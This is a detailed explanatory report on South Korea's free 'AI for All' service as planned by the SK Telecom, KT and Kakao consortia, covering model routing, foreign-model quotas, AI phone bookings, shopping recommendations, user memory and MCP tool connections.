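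Of the three consortia, Kakao's depends most on a single partner. LG AI Research developed both of the outside models on Kakao's list, so Kakao has fewer alternatives if LG's next model is poor or the two companies disagree. But LG belongs to Kakao's consortium and has its own stake in the service. SK Telecom has a wider choice of models, but they come from companies that compete with it for users.

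### Sending each request to a model

A service with several models needs a way to choose between them, which engineers call routing. A small program, often itself a small language model, estimates what kind of task a request involves and how difficult it is. It then picks a model from a list based on what each one does well, how quickly it answers and what it costs to run. Some systems also check the answer and, if it looks poor, pass the request to a stronger model.

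Suppose a large model uses ten units of computing per answer and a small one uses one. Answering 1,000 requests with the large model takes 10,000 units. If the router sends 700 easy requests to the small model and 300 to the large one, the total falls to 3,700. If the large model has to redo 100 of the small model's answers, the total rises to 4,700, still less than half the original figure. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why an operator with a free, unlimited service would want a router, and why the router has to be good. A bad answer that the check misses uses no extra computing, but it still reaches the user.

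KT calls its system a "token factory". 김 reported in October that KT was building it to connect several Korean models efficiently, and that it aimed to improve token efficiency by at least 20% by using a model suited to each task. If this means getting 20% more done with each token, a job that used to take 1,200 tokens would take 1,000. KT might instead mean the cost of producing each token, which smaller models could lower without shortening the answers. Either way, the target is hard to judge without a baseline. A 20% gain would be modest compared with sending everything to the largest model, but impressive compared with a router that already worked well.

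The router also has to keep the operator within the quotas. When the foreign share approaches the limit, the router has to send the next difficult request to a Korean model even if a foreign one would handle it better. More efficient Korean models make the quota slightly harder to meet. Suppose a service's Korean models write 80,000 tokens and its foreign model writes 20,000, exactly at the 20% limit. If the operator makes its Korean models 20% more efficient, they do the same work in about 66,700 tokens, and the foreign share rises to 23%, which breaks the rule. The government could avoid this by checking shares over a long period and allowing some margin, or by measuring something other than tokens.

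Switching between models within one conversation brings smaller problems. The new model has to receive what the user said earlier, or the user will have to repeat it. People also tend to notice that models differ in tone and in what they refuse to answer. If an operator reaches a foreign model through an API, the user's words go to the company that runs it. That fits badly with President Lee's insistence that Koreans manage their own data, though an operator could avoid it by running a downloadable foreign model on its own machines.

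### What "almost 90%" could mean

Bae raised expectations for these models by claiming that AI for All would be almost 90% as good as some paid foreign services. In July, according to Edaily, he had promised less specifically to use the results of the sovereign project to build "services capable of competing with foreign AI".

The August evaluation doesn't confirm a figure of 90%. The four teams averaged 22.5 of the 40 benchmark points, or 56%, and none scored above 75%. These percentages don't show how close the Korean models are to the best foreign ones, because full marks on the converted scale may not correspond to the best foreign model's score. According to 이, the sovereign project aims to reach about 95% of the level of the best models in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and agent tasks. 이 wrote a week after the evaluation that a considerable gap remained because the leading foreign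 models were improving faster.

The companies have been more modest than the minister. In October, Yoon Hyun-sang, who plans SK Telecom's AI assistant, said that the global companies were changing so quickly that SK Telecom was following them. Its approach was to release quickly and improve the service as customers responded. Lee Hong-cheol, an executive in charge of KT's agent business, said the quality of foreign AI services was very good but argued that they fell short in doing the errands people need done. His pitch is reasonable, but he concedes the point about quality, and KT is competing on errands instead.

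AsiaOne reports the minister's figure without explaining how it was measured or naming the foreign services, and several measures could produce it. It could be a ratio of benchmark scores. If a foreign model solved 60 of 100 problems and a Korean one solved 54, the Korean model would be at 90%. Easier tasks, such as summarising an email, would narrow the gap further, but the results would be a poor guide to performance on harder work. The minister may instead have meant test users' satisfaction. Bae was also speaking about a service, which can be better than the Korean models inside it if it has good search, access to government data and a foreign model for some of the hardest requests.

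The choice of foreign service matters as much. "Paid services offered by some foreign AI companies" could mean the best model on sale or a cheap subscription to last year's model. It is quite believable that companies with a few thousand chips between them could match last year's model, but matching the best one would be a remarkable achievement. Motif's benchmark results suggest that Korean developers can come near the leaders on particular tasks, though its usability scores suggest that this may not be enough to make people like a service.

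For an ordinary chatbot, 90% may well be good enough. For an agent, it depends on where the missing 10% falls, because errors accumulate over a long task. If a foreign agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, it finishes a ten-step benefit application without a mistake about 82% of the time. An agent 90% as reliable at each step would do so only about 28% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so the difference would probably be smaller, but it could still be alarming for benefit applications.

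The ministry has already recruited members of the public to rate Korean models, and it could check the claim with a similar panel. The panel would give the same everyday Korean tasks to the three AI for All services and to named paid foreign ones, without knowing which was which. A separate test could count how many government applications each service completed correctly. That test would be more useful, even though the foreign services lack the connections needed for most of it.

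## The SK Telecom consortium: AI by phone call and text message

SK Telecom's version of AI for All will open on 15 December under the name A.dot All (에이닷올). People will be able to use it by calling or texting a phone number. SK Telecom is also developing an AI that phones restaurants, hospitals and public offices for users, which is much harder and may not be ready in time.

The name A.dot All comes from A.dot (에이닷, also written "A."), SK Telecom's existing assistant. A.dot has about 10 million monthly users, according to The Korea Times' *SKT joins government's 'AI for All' initiative to expand public access* (2026). By late November, SK Telecom had chosen A.dot All and applied for the trademark, while KT and Kakao had filed for names without committing to them, according to 최 and 윤 (2026) in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*. The service's screens will show the name next to the shared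 brand, 모두의 AI, according to 김 (2026) in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*.

The tender required a distinct service, so SK Telecom can't just relabel A.dot as A.dot All. 김 (2026), in *[현장] '모두의 AI' 연내 출시 속도…3개 컨소시엄 핵심 전략은*, reported that Minister Bae warned the operators at the September briefing that people would be very disappointed if their first experience was much like what phone companies and platforms already offered. SK Telecom has particular reason to worry, since it will run two assistants with almost the same name.

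### Who is in the consortium

The consortium has 20 member companies and institutions, including SK Telecom itself, according to the company's release of 19 August. 박 (2026), in *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*, left SK Telecom out of the count and wrote that it was working with 19 companies, while 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*, counted all 20 members.

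| Contribution | Members |
|---|---|
| Overall management, main model, chatbot and agents | SK Telecom |
| Search, especially for young people | Liner |
| Cards and payments | Shinhan Card, Hana Card |
| Maps and transport | Tmap Mobility |
| Health | Goodoc, Soundable Health |
| Insurance | Habit Factory |
| Education | Elice Group |
| Television and other media | SK Broadband |
| Links to public data | Persona AI |
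| Care | A national support centre for older people who live alone |
| Help for small businesses and with tax | Channel Corporation, Alfred, and the computing arm of the tax accountants' association |
| AI models and infrastructure | Nota (making models more efficient), SelectStar (training data), 에이투시스 (choosing a model for each request) |
| AI security | AIM Intelligence |
| Finding more partners | Hashed Ventures |

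Some reports give a total of 31 because they also count 11 businesses that signed separate cooperation agreements. Those 11 include Hana Bank, NH Nonghyup Bank and T-Money Mobility, according to Kim (2026). Kim's article, *KTCorporation Selected as “AI for Everyone” Provider*, is about SK Telecom despite its headline. Kim also reports that the consortium came first in the second round of the selection. The ministry has said only that the three winners' scores were close.

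SK Telecom describes its role as an "AI orchestrator". Its system chooses a model for a request, then passes the job to the partner whose service can finish it, according to Financial News' *SK Telecom Co., Ltd. (SKT) Partners with Finance, Education, and Healthcare Companies* (2026). The user would not need to know which company did the work. SK Telecom planned to start by testing only Korean models, including its own A.X K2, without using the foreign allowance.

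The support centre for older people is an unusual partner for a project like this, but it could be one of the most useful, because someone who has never used a chatbot is unlikely to read about A.dot All in the technology press but might try a number that a care worker gives them.

### Reaching the AI without an app

A user calls a set number and tells an AI agent what they want, and the agent searches for an answer or starts the task. Kim Ji-hoon, who heads SK Telecom's AI business, described this "appless" use in an interview with 서 (2026), in *[모두의 AI②] SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부*. Texting the number works similarly. An app will also let users ask the AI to phone somebody.

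In a voice call, speech recognition turns the caller's words into text for the language model, and speech synthesis reads the model's reply aloud. Both steps add time that a typed chat doesn't need, and a pause that nobody would notice on a screen can feel long on the phone. If speech recognition gets a name or a date wrong, the model works from the wrong request, and the caller may not find out until the end.

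SK Telecom wants to reach older people and others who are not used to apps. They can use the phone line without installing anything or learning a menu, and they are already in the habit of making calls.

But some tasks are harder without a screen. A caller can remember one clinic's opening hours, but probably not the addresses of five clinics, so a follow-up text message would help. Proving who is calling is harder. SK Telecom plans to issue certificates by linking to Government24 and PASS, but PASS is a smartphone app. The people who most need the phone line might therefore be able to ask it questions but still need help with tasks such as getting certificates. In October, SK Telecom was still examining problems with identity checks, security and payment.

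Kakao and LG Uplus plan to release a basic phone AI of their own this year, so SK Telecom won't be the only one offering AI by phone for long, if at all.

### How the AI would book a restaurant

Calls in the other direction, from the AI to a business, are the more ambitious part of the plan. SK Telecom's Yoon Hyun-sang explained the restaurant example at a seminar in Seoul on 14 October, and 김 reported the steps:

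1. The user asks for a restaurant booking, and the AI looks for suitable places.
2. The user chooses one.
3. The AI calls the restaurant from the user's own phone number.
4. It tells the owner that it is an AI agent acting for the user.
5. It checks the time and the number of people, and asks about anything else that matters to the user, such as parking, a private room or whether a dog can come.

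Kim reports that SK Telecom has also promised that users will give final approval before the AI acts. It isn't obvious when the AI should get that approval during a phone call. Suppose the user wants a table at 7:00 and the restaurant owner offers 7:30. The AI could accept without asking, keep the owner waiting while it checks with the user, or hang up and call back later. The simplest solution would be for the user to set limits beforehand, such as any time between 6:30 and 8:00.

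When the AI calls from the user's number, the restaurant can call back if something changes, and the owner may recognise a regular customer. But the call also ties the user to whatever the AI does. If it books the wrong evening and nobody turns up, the owner will have the user's number, not SK Telecom's. SK Telecom controls the calls on its own mobile lines, which numbered about 22.5 million in June. AI for All is also for customers of KT and LG Uplus, and it is unclear how calling from their numbers would work.

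The alternative is to book through an API. The AI sends the date, time and party size to a reservation company's system, which checks for a free table and returns a confirmation. This takes a moment, works at any hour and gives both sides the same written record. But it only works for restaurants that have joined the reservation service, and only for details the service handles. Yoon argued for calling because a person on the phone can answer almost any question and nearly every restaurant has a phone.

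A call can go wrong in many more ways than an API request. The owner may not answer during the dinner rush, or may hang up after learning that the caller is an AI. The kitchen may be too loud for speech recognition. The restaurant may want a deposit, which the AI may not be able to pay. Even when a call seems to go well, the agreement is only spoken, so the AI may record seven o'clock while the owner writes down eight. A follow-up text to the restaurant would catch some of these mistakes.

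The calls also burden restaurants. Most people call only one or two places because calling five takes effort, but an AI removes that effort. If 30 users each asked it to check five restaurants for the same evening, the owners would answer 150 calls for at most 30 bookings. Some would probably stop taking calls from AI agents, which would make the function less useful for everyone. SK Telecom would therefore do better to use an API wherever one exists and phone only the restaurants without one.

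The same function can make personal calls. A user who can't talk could have the AI tell their family they will be home late, or ask if anyone needs anything from the shop. These calls are technically easier than bookings but may be stranger for the person who answers. A parent who sees their child's number and hears a machine could easily suspect a scam.

SK Telecom's executives want people to judge the service by whether it finishes such tasks. Yu Kyung-sang, who heads the company's AI unit, wanted to count completed tasks instead of conversations because errors build up over an agent's many steps (안, 2026, *SKT AI CIC장 "모두의 AI, 대화 아닌 '완료된 일'로 평가돼야"*). Kim Ji-hoon also said the success rate matters more than the number of monthly users.

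That is a good standard, but it depends on what counts as a success. If the AI calls a restaurant that turns out to be full, it has made the call properly, but the user still has no table. Counting that call as a success would make the service look much more useful than users find it.

### Hospitals and job openings

The hospital example combines three members' services. Goodoc helps the user find a hospital, the service checks how many people are waiting, and Tmap gives directions. In a prototype that Kim Ji-hoon described in September, the user looks for a hospital open at night. The AI calls the hospital to ask about the current queue, which an online search can't easily show.

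This may be a better use of a phone call than the restaurant booking. The question is short, the answer is usually a number, and the AI doesn't commit the user to anything. A mistake would normally mean a longer wait. The main weakness is that the number can change before the patient arrives. The hospital's night staff may also tire of repeated calls from machines. A direct link to the hospital's queue would be better for both patients and staff.

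SK Telecom's other health plans carry more risk. The service would collect a person's check-up results, treatment history and prescriptions in one place and explain them in simpler language. It would point out results that need another test and, when a user enters symptoms, suggest nearby hospitals and help with an appointment. Users may have no way of knowing that the AI has overlooked a worrying test result, whereas they can easily check whether a restaurant has parking.

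Proactive suggestions, where the AI contacts the user first, are a gentler way to begin. A job seeker would give the AI a CV and some openings that interest them, and it would report new openings as they appeared. SK Telecom is also preparing a function that analyses the CV to suggest other kinds of work. Kim adds that the service would mention relevant youth employment policies, notify users of application deadlines, and help with cover letters and interview preparation. For small business owners, it would organise sales, expenses and tax information and look for government support.

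A poor job suggestion wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so fairly frequent mistakes are acceptable. Annoying notifications are a bigger problem, because people who turn them off will also miss the good suggestions.

### Releasing early and improving later

SK Telecom planned to release the service quickly and improve it based on customers' reactions, starting with the closed beta. Kim Ji-hoon said in September that the beta would contain some of the functions due in December, and that SK Telecom would use it mainly to test whether certain important answers were good enough. By the end of the year, the company had to have a few agents that could carry out tasks, in addition to the chatbot and the public AI agent.

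A.dot All will have 60 days between the start of its closed beta and its public launch, which is short even by SK Telecom's own standards. A.dot Note, the company's tool for writing up meetings, spent a year in beta before its full release in June (서, 2026, *SKT '에이닷 노트' 베타 1년 만에 정식 출시*).

Releasing early is harder to justify for phone calls than for a chatbot. Chatbot users can often spot a bad answer and ask again, but with phone calls a restaurant owner or a hospital receptionist has to deal with the mistakes without having chosen to test anything. Early release may also suit older users badly, because they are probably more likely to stop calling than to report a fault. Kim Ji-hoon has said that getting people to return within a week is much harder than getting them to try a service once.

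On 2 December, the public could not yet use any of these functions.

| Function | Status on 2 December | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot and search | In closed beta | SK Telecom planned both for October (김); the beta began on 16 October (유) |
| Access by phone call and text message | Announced for 15 December | 김 |
| Calls to restaurants, shops and public offices | Announced | In development in October (김); still a plan in late November (최 and 윤) |
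| Calls to family | Announced | In development in October (김) |
| Hospital search, queue and directions | Announced | Prototype of the call to a hospital in September (서) |
| Explanation of health records | Announced | Still a plan in late November (최 and 윤) |
| Job suggestions | Announced | In development in October (김) |

SK Telecom may still include a few of the announced functions on 15 December, because Kim Ji-hoon's plan requires some working agents by the end of the year. But 최 and 윤 expect all three operators to concentrate on chatbots in 2026 and connect specialised agents from 2027, so A.dot All will probably handle incoming calls better than outgoing ones at first.

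## The KT consortium: AI inside search, shopping and television

KT wants people to come across its AI on the websites and televisions they already use. Someone comparing products on a shopping site could ask it a question without opening another app. KT will also run its own app and website, because the tender requires a separate service, but it is counting on its partners' sites to bring in users. The first release will mainly answer questions, and KT plans to add bookings and payments in stages.

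In September, KT called the project Ieum (이음), Korean for a join or connection. It later filed for a provisional name, Ieum Cube (이음큐브). On 2 December, 김 used the name Ieum Cube for the service KT will launch on 15 December, so the name now appears to be final.

### The 17 members

KT gathered the heads and senior managers of the consortium's 17 member companies, including KT, in Seoul on 12 October to check their progress. *KT '모두의 AI' 17개 기업, 서비스 완성도 점검* (박, 2026) names all 17 companies.

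| Role | Members |
|---|---|
| Overall management, platform and its own model | KT |
| AI models | Upstage, Motif Technologies, NC AI |
| Chips and computing | Rebellions, Lablup, VESSL AI |
| Search | Daum |
| Education | EBS (the public educational broadcaster), Mathpresso (a study app) |
| Shopping, property and payments | Musinsa, ConnectWave (the owner of Danawa), Zigbang, BC Card |
| Public services | Saltlux |
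| Financial information | DeepSearch |
| Turning speech into text | ActionPower |

KT calls this a "full-stack" strategy, according to *KTCorporation Adopts a Full-Stack Strategy for 'AI for Everyone'* (Kang, 2026). The term means that the members cover everything from the infrastructure to the services people use. Rebellions makes neural processing units (NPUs), chips built specifically to run AI models, and KT plans to use them alongside Nvidia's GPUs. The government wants stronger Korean AI chips, and a busy public service would test them much harder than a demonstration.

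Daum is probably the partner KT needs most. It supplies the search results, and users will at first sign in with a Daum account. Lee Jin-hyung, the KT executive who presented the plan in September, said KT would draw on Daum's 48 million accounts, according to 서 (2026), in *KT "'모두의 AI'로 검색·쇼핑·공공 연결…국산 AI 5종 최적 활용"*. That is almost one for every person in the country, so many of them have probably not been used for years. Lee also said that KT would rely mainly on Upstage's Solar, although KT's August plan had named its own Mi:dm as the main model.

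Five to seven more companies, including some from finance and from hotel and restaurant booking, had asked to join the consortium by September. Lee said they would be too late for the December launch, but that KT would keep adding partners in February and March.

### Asking about an air conditioner

Ieum Inside is KT's name for the version of the AI that appears within other companies' services. KT gives each partner a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that the partner adds to its site or app. The code adds a "bubble button" that opens the AI when tapped. 이 (2026) reported in *"앱 설치 없이 포털·쇼핑서 바로 쓴다"…KT, 대국민 AI '이음' 승부수* that KT chose this approach because it doubted that general search and conversation would be enough to attract people used to ChatGPT.

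KT's usual example is someone shopping for a window air conditioner on Danawa:

1. The shopper searches Danawa for window air conditioners and taps the button.
2. The AI asks about other conditions, such as where the unit will go.
3. It fetches details of products on sale from Danawa's database.
4. It compares their prices, power use and main features.
5. The shopper chooses one and goes on to buy it.

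The question about installation is useful because a shopper can't use a window unit that doesn't fit the frame. The link to the database may be the bigger advantage over an ordinary chatbot, which can recommend a model but leaves the shopper to check whether a shop still sells it and for how much.

Many AI services connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for linking models to tools. KT says it will also connect to its partners' databases. A partner's tool might offer only a keyword search, while a database connection could let the AI filter products by width, price and power use at once. The results would still depend on what sellers had entered, so if they left out the power use, the AI would have to report it as missing or guess.

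Power use is a good test of whether the AI adds anything to a list sorted by price. In an invented example, one unit costs 600,000 won and draws 0.9 kilowatts, and another costs 700,000 won and draws 0.6. Over 90 summer days, at six hours a day, the second unit saves 162 kilowatt-hours. At 200 won per kilowatt-hour, that is 32,400 won a year, so the savings cover the price difference after about three summers. A tenant moving next year should probably buy the cheaper unit, and a family that is staying the other. To give good advice, the AI would have to ask how long the shopper expected to use it.

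The other sites would work similarly. A user could ask for a flat that suits their commute and budget, and the AI would suggest areas and apartment complexes, with recent sale prices and nearby amenities. On Daum, the AI could start from a search and add information from Daum's finance pages, mail and online communities.

KT also plans to offer the AI on Genie TV, its internet television service. This may suit people who rarely use apps, and comparing five air conditioners is much easier on a television than over SK Telecom's phone line. But households usually share a television, so the AI can't tell who is asking unless people identify themselves, and anyone in the room can see personal reminders on the screen.

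### Remembering the user

KT plans to let the AI remember a user's conversations, interests and habits, so people don't have to explain their situation every time. 이 reports that KT sees this as a way to stand out, because what any operator can do with public services depends on which APIs the government opens. The service will have separate tabs for personal and public matters.

Software usually provides this kind of memory without changing the language model. It saves facts from earlier conversations, finds the relevant ones when the user asks something new, and adds them to the request it sends to the model. To send reminders, another program also has to check dates and start messages unprompted.

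김 describes a KT video about a small-business owner who makes deliveries. The AI warns the owner that a vehicle inspection is due, finds a nearby inspection centre, helps book a visit and adds the appointment to the calendar. The example is well chosen because inspections are easy to forget and someone who drives for a living has a lot to lose from missing one.

But if the AI relies on something the owner said a year ago, and the owner has since changed vans, it will give the wrong inspection deadline. An owner who trusts the reminders may then miss the real one. Users will need an easy way to see and correct what the AI has stored. KT's property example is less risky. The AI would tell users about new listings or sale prices for apartments they had shown interest in, and missing an alert would usually matter less than missing an inspection.

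Memory is also harder to provide across several companies' sites because each has its own accounts. KT plans to introduce OAuth in the first half of 2027, according to 안 (2026), in *"여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥 [종합]*. OAuth is a standard that lets users connect one service to another without sharing their password. Until then, the AI on Zigbang may not have access to what a user told it on Danawa.

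### Pictures and 3D characters

NC AI, which comes from the games industry, is providing technology for images, sound and 3D objects. KT has shown sample screens in which the AI turns a character into a 3D model and links it to related products. Because a 3D model describes an object's whole shape, a screen can show the object from any angle and a printer can make it. 박 (2026) reported in *"말 한마디면 알아서 척척"…KT '모두의 AI' 12월 출격* that visitors to KT's stand at an AI exhibition in Seoul in October could design a character and print it.

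This is hardly an essential public service, but it could persuade some people, especially younger ones, to try the AI. KT might later limit it or charge for it, since the promise of free and unlimited use covers only essential functions.

### What comes in December and what comes later

KT designed its closed beta mainly to test whether the AI understood questions and found the right information. Testers could ask about the weather, shares, well-known people, cars, property and government policies. A question about a television drama would bring up its plot and cast, the actors' other work, and any book or comic it was based on. KT planned to admit more testers and add more tasks in November.

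| Function | When KT plans to offer it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to everyday questions | December | 박 |
| Property and shopping information | December | 김 |
| Memory and personal alerts | December | 김 |
| 3D characters | December | 김 |
| Bookings and payments | In stages after the launch | 박 |
| One login for partner services | First half of 2027 | 안 |
| An agent for office work and programming on a PC | First half of 2027 | 서 |
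| Help with farming and starting a business | Later, with no date | 최 and 윤 |

The delivery worker's example therefore probably won't work in full at first. The AI may give the warning in December, but the owner may still have to book the inspection. The same goes for KT's travel example, in which the AI finds and books a place to stay, adds the trip to the calendar and sends a reminder.

Caution about bookings seems sensible. Lee Kyung-nam, who runs Daum's search division, acknowledged in October that the AI could misunderstand someone and make a booking they didn't want. KT's consortium planned to examine this risk during the beta and was still discussing with partners how much authority the AI should have over the final step.

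### Whether it is a separate service

The ministry requires each operator to launch a distinct service. A service spread across shops, a web portal and a television could look like extra features for existing products, which would not meet that requirement.

KT seems to meet this condition. In August it said it would launch an app and a website where a general agent connects to the public agent and specialised services, according to Financial News' *KT says it will bring AI into everyday life nationwide* (2026). The buttons on partner sites would then be additional ways to reach that service.

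Some of KT's language makes the distinction less clear. Lee Jin-hyung described the project as using Daum's search information and accounts to move to a new "AI mode", which sounds like rebuilding Daum's search. A practical test would be whether somebody who never visits Daum or Danawa can get the whole service from KT's app. If so, it shouldn't matter that most people arrive through a shop, but if the best functions work only on partner sites, the app will do little more than satisfy the rule.

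The arrangement also makes users harder to count. One person might tap the button on Danawa, search on Daum and ask a question on the television, and KT could count them three times unless it linked the visits. 이 puts the combined reach of the members' services at more than 60 million, which is more than the population, so it must count many people more than once. The ministry expects to judge operators partly by their user numbers and will need a common rule for counting them.

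### Whether the shopping advice is impartial

The AI may recommend products from members of the consortium, such as Musinsa, which sells clothes, and Zigbang, which advertises property. Danawa has a less direct interest in the recommendations because it compares offers from many sellers, but price-comparison sites usually earn their money from the sellers they list.

Neither KT nor the ministry appears to have explained how the AI will treat shops outside the consortium, or whether a partner can pay for a better position. The closest thing to an answer is Lee Kyung-nam's statement in October that the service would give reliable answers by using "verified partners". That should ensure that the products exist and the prices are right, but the list can still leave out the cheapest shop.

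The tender allows operators to carry advertising in their specialised services, which leaves room for a conflict of interest. 이 reports that KT's own ideas for making money are credits, tokens and paid agents for professional work. These don't include sales commissions, though commissions would be an obvious temptation for the operator of a free service that takes people through to a purchase.

Omissions may be a bigger problem than paid rankings. Someone who asks KT's own app for a winter coat and gets five from Musinsa may think they are the best five available, particularly with the government's brand on the screen, whereas a shopper who taps a button on Musinsa's site knows whose clothes they are looking at. This could happen without anybody intending to favour a member, because the AI has reliable prices and stock only from companies that have connected their databases. Lee Jin-hyung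 has offered the SDK to outside companies, which would help if competing shops accepted it.

KT could reduce the problem by labelling advertisements and stating which shops each comparison covers. NIPA could also test the rankings by giving the AI the same products twice, with the sellers' names swapped, and checking whether the order changed. To find missing shops, its testers would have to compare the AI's recommendations with prices elsewhere.

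## The Kakao consortium: AI inside the country's main messaging app

Kakao's version of AI for All will open inside KakaoTalk on 15 December under the name Toktok Baksa (톡톡박사), roughly "Doctor Talk-Talk". Users will chat with a character, Boksimi (복심이), to ask questions, keep track of tasks and apply for services. Kakao plans to add a marketplace later where outside companies can offer their own agents.

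Kakao chose the service's name late. On 19 November it applied for two trademarks, 톡톡박사 and 닥터톡톡 ("Dr.TalkTalk"). Four days later, a Kakao official said the company had secured the names in advance for various AI services and had not decided what to call this one, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 카카오표 모두의 AI, 상표명 '톡톡' 유력*. 김 gave 톡톡박사 as the launch name on 2 December. The trademark applications also cover placing orders, answering phone calls, tax advice and mobile payments. Companies often claim more in such applications than they later sell, so this is only weak evidence of what the service will do.

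### The 15 members

The consortium's 15 members are Kakao and the 14 partners it announced on 19 August, according to 박 (2026) in *카카오, IT·의료·금융 등 14개사와 '모두의 AI' 사업 출사표*.

| Role | Members |
|---|---|
| Overall management, KakaoTalk and its own models | Kakao |
| Cloud and data centres | Kakao Enterprise |
| Phone service, large-scale testing, running the models and GPUs | LG Uplus |
| AI models and checks on their safety | LG AI Research |
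| Links to public systems and data | LG CNS |
| Home appliances | LG Electronics |
| Checking the quality of the health AI | Seoul National University Hospital, Lunit |
| Checking that older people can use the care AI safely | Wonderful Platform |
| Finance, tax and jobs | Shinhan Bank, Jobis & Villains, Worksphere |
| Teaching people to use AI | Day1Company |
| Data quality | Crowdworks |
| Korean AI chips | FuriosaAI |

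Sources count the consortium's companies differently. *Kakao and LG Corp. Selected for 'AI for Everyone' Initiative* (Han, 2026) leaves out Day1Company, so its list reaches 14 only with Kakao included. Some later reports give a total of 34 because they add 19 companies from a looser alliance.

LG Uplus is closer to a joint operator than a supplier. Ko Jin-tae, who heads strategy for its business division, said Kakao was very strong in apps, while LG Uplus was responsible for running the models and GPUs together, according to 정 (2026), in *[모두의 AI③] 카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스*. The consortium planned to use two of Kakao's Kanana models and two of LG's EXAONE models.

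Kakao's health partners, Seoul National University Hospital and Lunit, also have an unusual job. They are supposed to check whether Kakao's health AI is good enough, whereas SK Telecom's partner Goodoc helps people find a hospital. The checks by the hospital and Lunit could be very valuable if the two can block a feature that fails, but 박's account of their role does not mention that power.

### Finding the AI in KakaoTalk

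Kakao wants KakaoTalk's roughly 49 million users to reach the AI without installing a separate app or learning a new interface, Nam (2026) reported in September in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*. This removes several steps at which people give up on a new AI app: finding it, installing it, creating an account and remembering to open it again. Many people who would never do all that already open KakaoTalk every day to message their families.

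Kim Se-woong, the Kakao vice president in charge of the project, cited the early growth of Kakao Pay, a payment service that began inside KakaoTalk, as a reason to expect 5 million monthly users by the end of the year. The comparison is encouraging but a little generous. Payments fit naturally into a messaging app because people often need to send money to someone they are chatting with, while a question about welfare benefits has no such connection to a chat.

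김 reported in October that users will be able to open the service from KakaoTalk's friends tab or chat list. For the beta, Kakao expected people to select an AI for All channel in the chat list, which would take them to the service's own screen. A channel is an account that a business or public body uses to communicate with KakaoTalk users. Kim told 정 that Kakao planned to add the service to the app's main screens after the beta.

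That placement could make a large difference. The AI could reach KakaoTalk's 49 million users, but they could easily miss a channel halfway down a crowded chat list. Kakao also plans to publicise the service through its other channels and KakaoTalk's digital wallet, and through LG Uplus's text messages, app and website, according to mt.co.kr's *Using 'Everyone's AI' via KakaoTalk"...Kakao and LG Join Hands* (2026). The consortium will offer in-person advice and lessons to older people who are not used to digital services.

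### Phone calls and home appliances

LG Uplus is preparing a second way to use the AI for people who don't want to use KakaoTalk. Han reported that, according to Ko, users would reach the AI with a single phone call, without installing an app or signing up.

Callers don't have to sign up, which makes the first call easy but leaves LG Uplus with the same identity problem as SK Telecom. The AI can explain who qualifies for a heating subsidy, for example, but it has to verify the caller's identity to apply for one. A phone number is weak proof of identity because relatives answer each other's phones and fraudsters can fake numbers.

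Kim said that when the AI couldn't finish a task in one go, it would send further guidance after the call by KakaoTalk notification or text message. A caller could ask about the subsidy by phone, for example, and receive the list of required documents in writing. This won't help much if the caller has trouble reading messages, but Ko said LG Uplus would also use its shops to reach vulnerable groups.

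LG Electronics will connect the service to home appliances, but the September announcement did not specify which appliances or when. A kitchen appliance with a microphone might be useful for asking about the weather or a recipe but, like KT's television, not for anything private.

The two additions may not be ready on 15 December. When 김 described the three launches on 2 December, the report mentioned phone access for SK Telecom and television for KT, but only KakaoTalk for Kakao.

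### One platform behind several screens

Kakao is building the user interface separately from the platform that handles requests. KakaoTalk opens a web page, which sends the user's request to the platform. The platform chooses a model and any agents or tools it needs, then returns the answer to the page. KakaoTalk only has to open the page, so a PC browser can open it too.

*카카오, '모두의 AI' 연내 출시…MAU 500만명 목표* (변, 2026) describes a separate service that people can reach through KakaoTalk or directly on the web, which fits the tender's requirement for a distinct service. Kakao should also be able to change much of the service without asking everyone to update KakaoTalk.

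Other organisations, such as a bank or a city government, could put their own screens in front of the same platform. Kim said that Kakao initially separated the screen from the platform mainly to make the service easy to attach to KakaoTalk, but that Government24, the state's online portal, could also serve as the screen. Kakao's design would let a partner keep its own screen and use Kakao's agents behind it, whereas KT wants partners to add its AI button to their sites.

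The arrangement has some drawbacks. KakaoTalk already has an account for each user, but another company's site would need a reliable way to identify users to the platform. People might not realise that Kakao was handling their request. A fault in the platform could also stop the service everywhere at once.

| Way to reach the service | Latest position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| KakaoTalk | Due on 15 December | 김 |
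| Web browser | Planned in October | 변 |
| Phone call through LG Uplus | Still a plan in late November | 최 and 윤 |
| LG home appliances | Still a plan in late November | 최 and 윤 |
| Government24 or another company's service | A possibility that Kim raised in October | 김 |

Kakao has used two slogans for what this platform should eventually offer. The September announcement used "One Person, One AI Agent", while Chung Shin-a, the chief executive, spoke of one person with N agents, meaning any number. The two are compatible if the user talks to one agent that passes jobs to others, which seems to be the intention.

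### How a model uses an outside tool

An agent needs other software to carry out the steps of a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic published in 2024, sets a common format for the agent's requests and the software's replies.

Suppose a clinic wants AI services to find free appointments for health check-ups:

1. The clinic's developer sets up a program called an MCP server. It provides a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the details it needs, such as a date and a district.
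2. The AI service fetches the list and gives it to the model along with the user's request.
3. The model selects the appointment tool and writes out the date and district in the required format.
4. The AI service sends this to the clinic's server, which searches the calendar and returns the free times.
5. The model reads the times and asks the user which one to book.

A common format saves developers a lot of work. If Kakao's four models each needed a separate connection to each of 50 outside services, developers would have to build 200. With a shared standard, they need about 54, one for each model and each service. MCP also lets them reuse tools they built for other AI services. A format of Kakao's own could reduce the number of connections similarly, but developers would have to learn it just for Kakao.

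The standard does not cover the quality of tools. The model chooses tools largely based on descriptions their developers write, and two clinics could both claim to offer the earliest appointments. An outside agent may use its own model to plan several steps before returning a result, but Kakao's platform can still call it much as it would call a simple tool.

### From PlayMCP to the marketplace

PlayMCP is Kakao's platform for outside developers to test such agents. Kakao plans to connect it to a marketplace where users choose agents for particular purposes, as they would apps in an app store. The company has given only an outline of how the two will connect.

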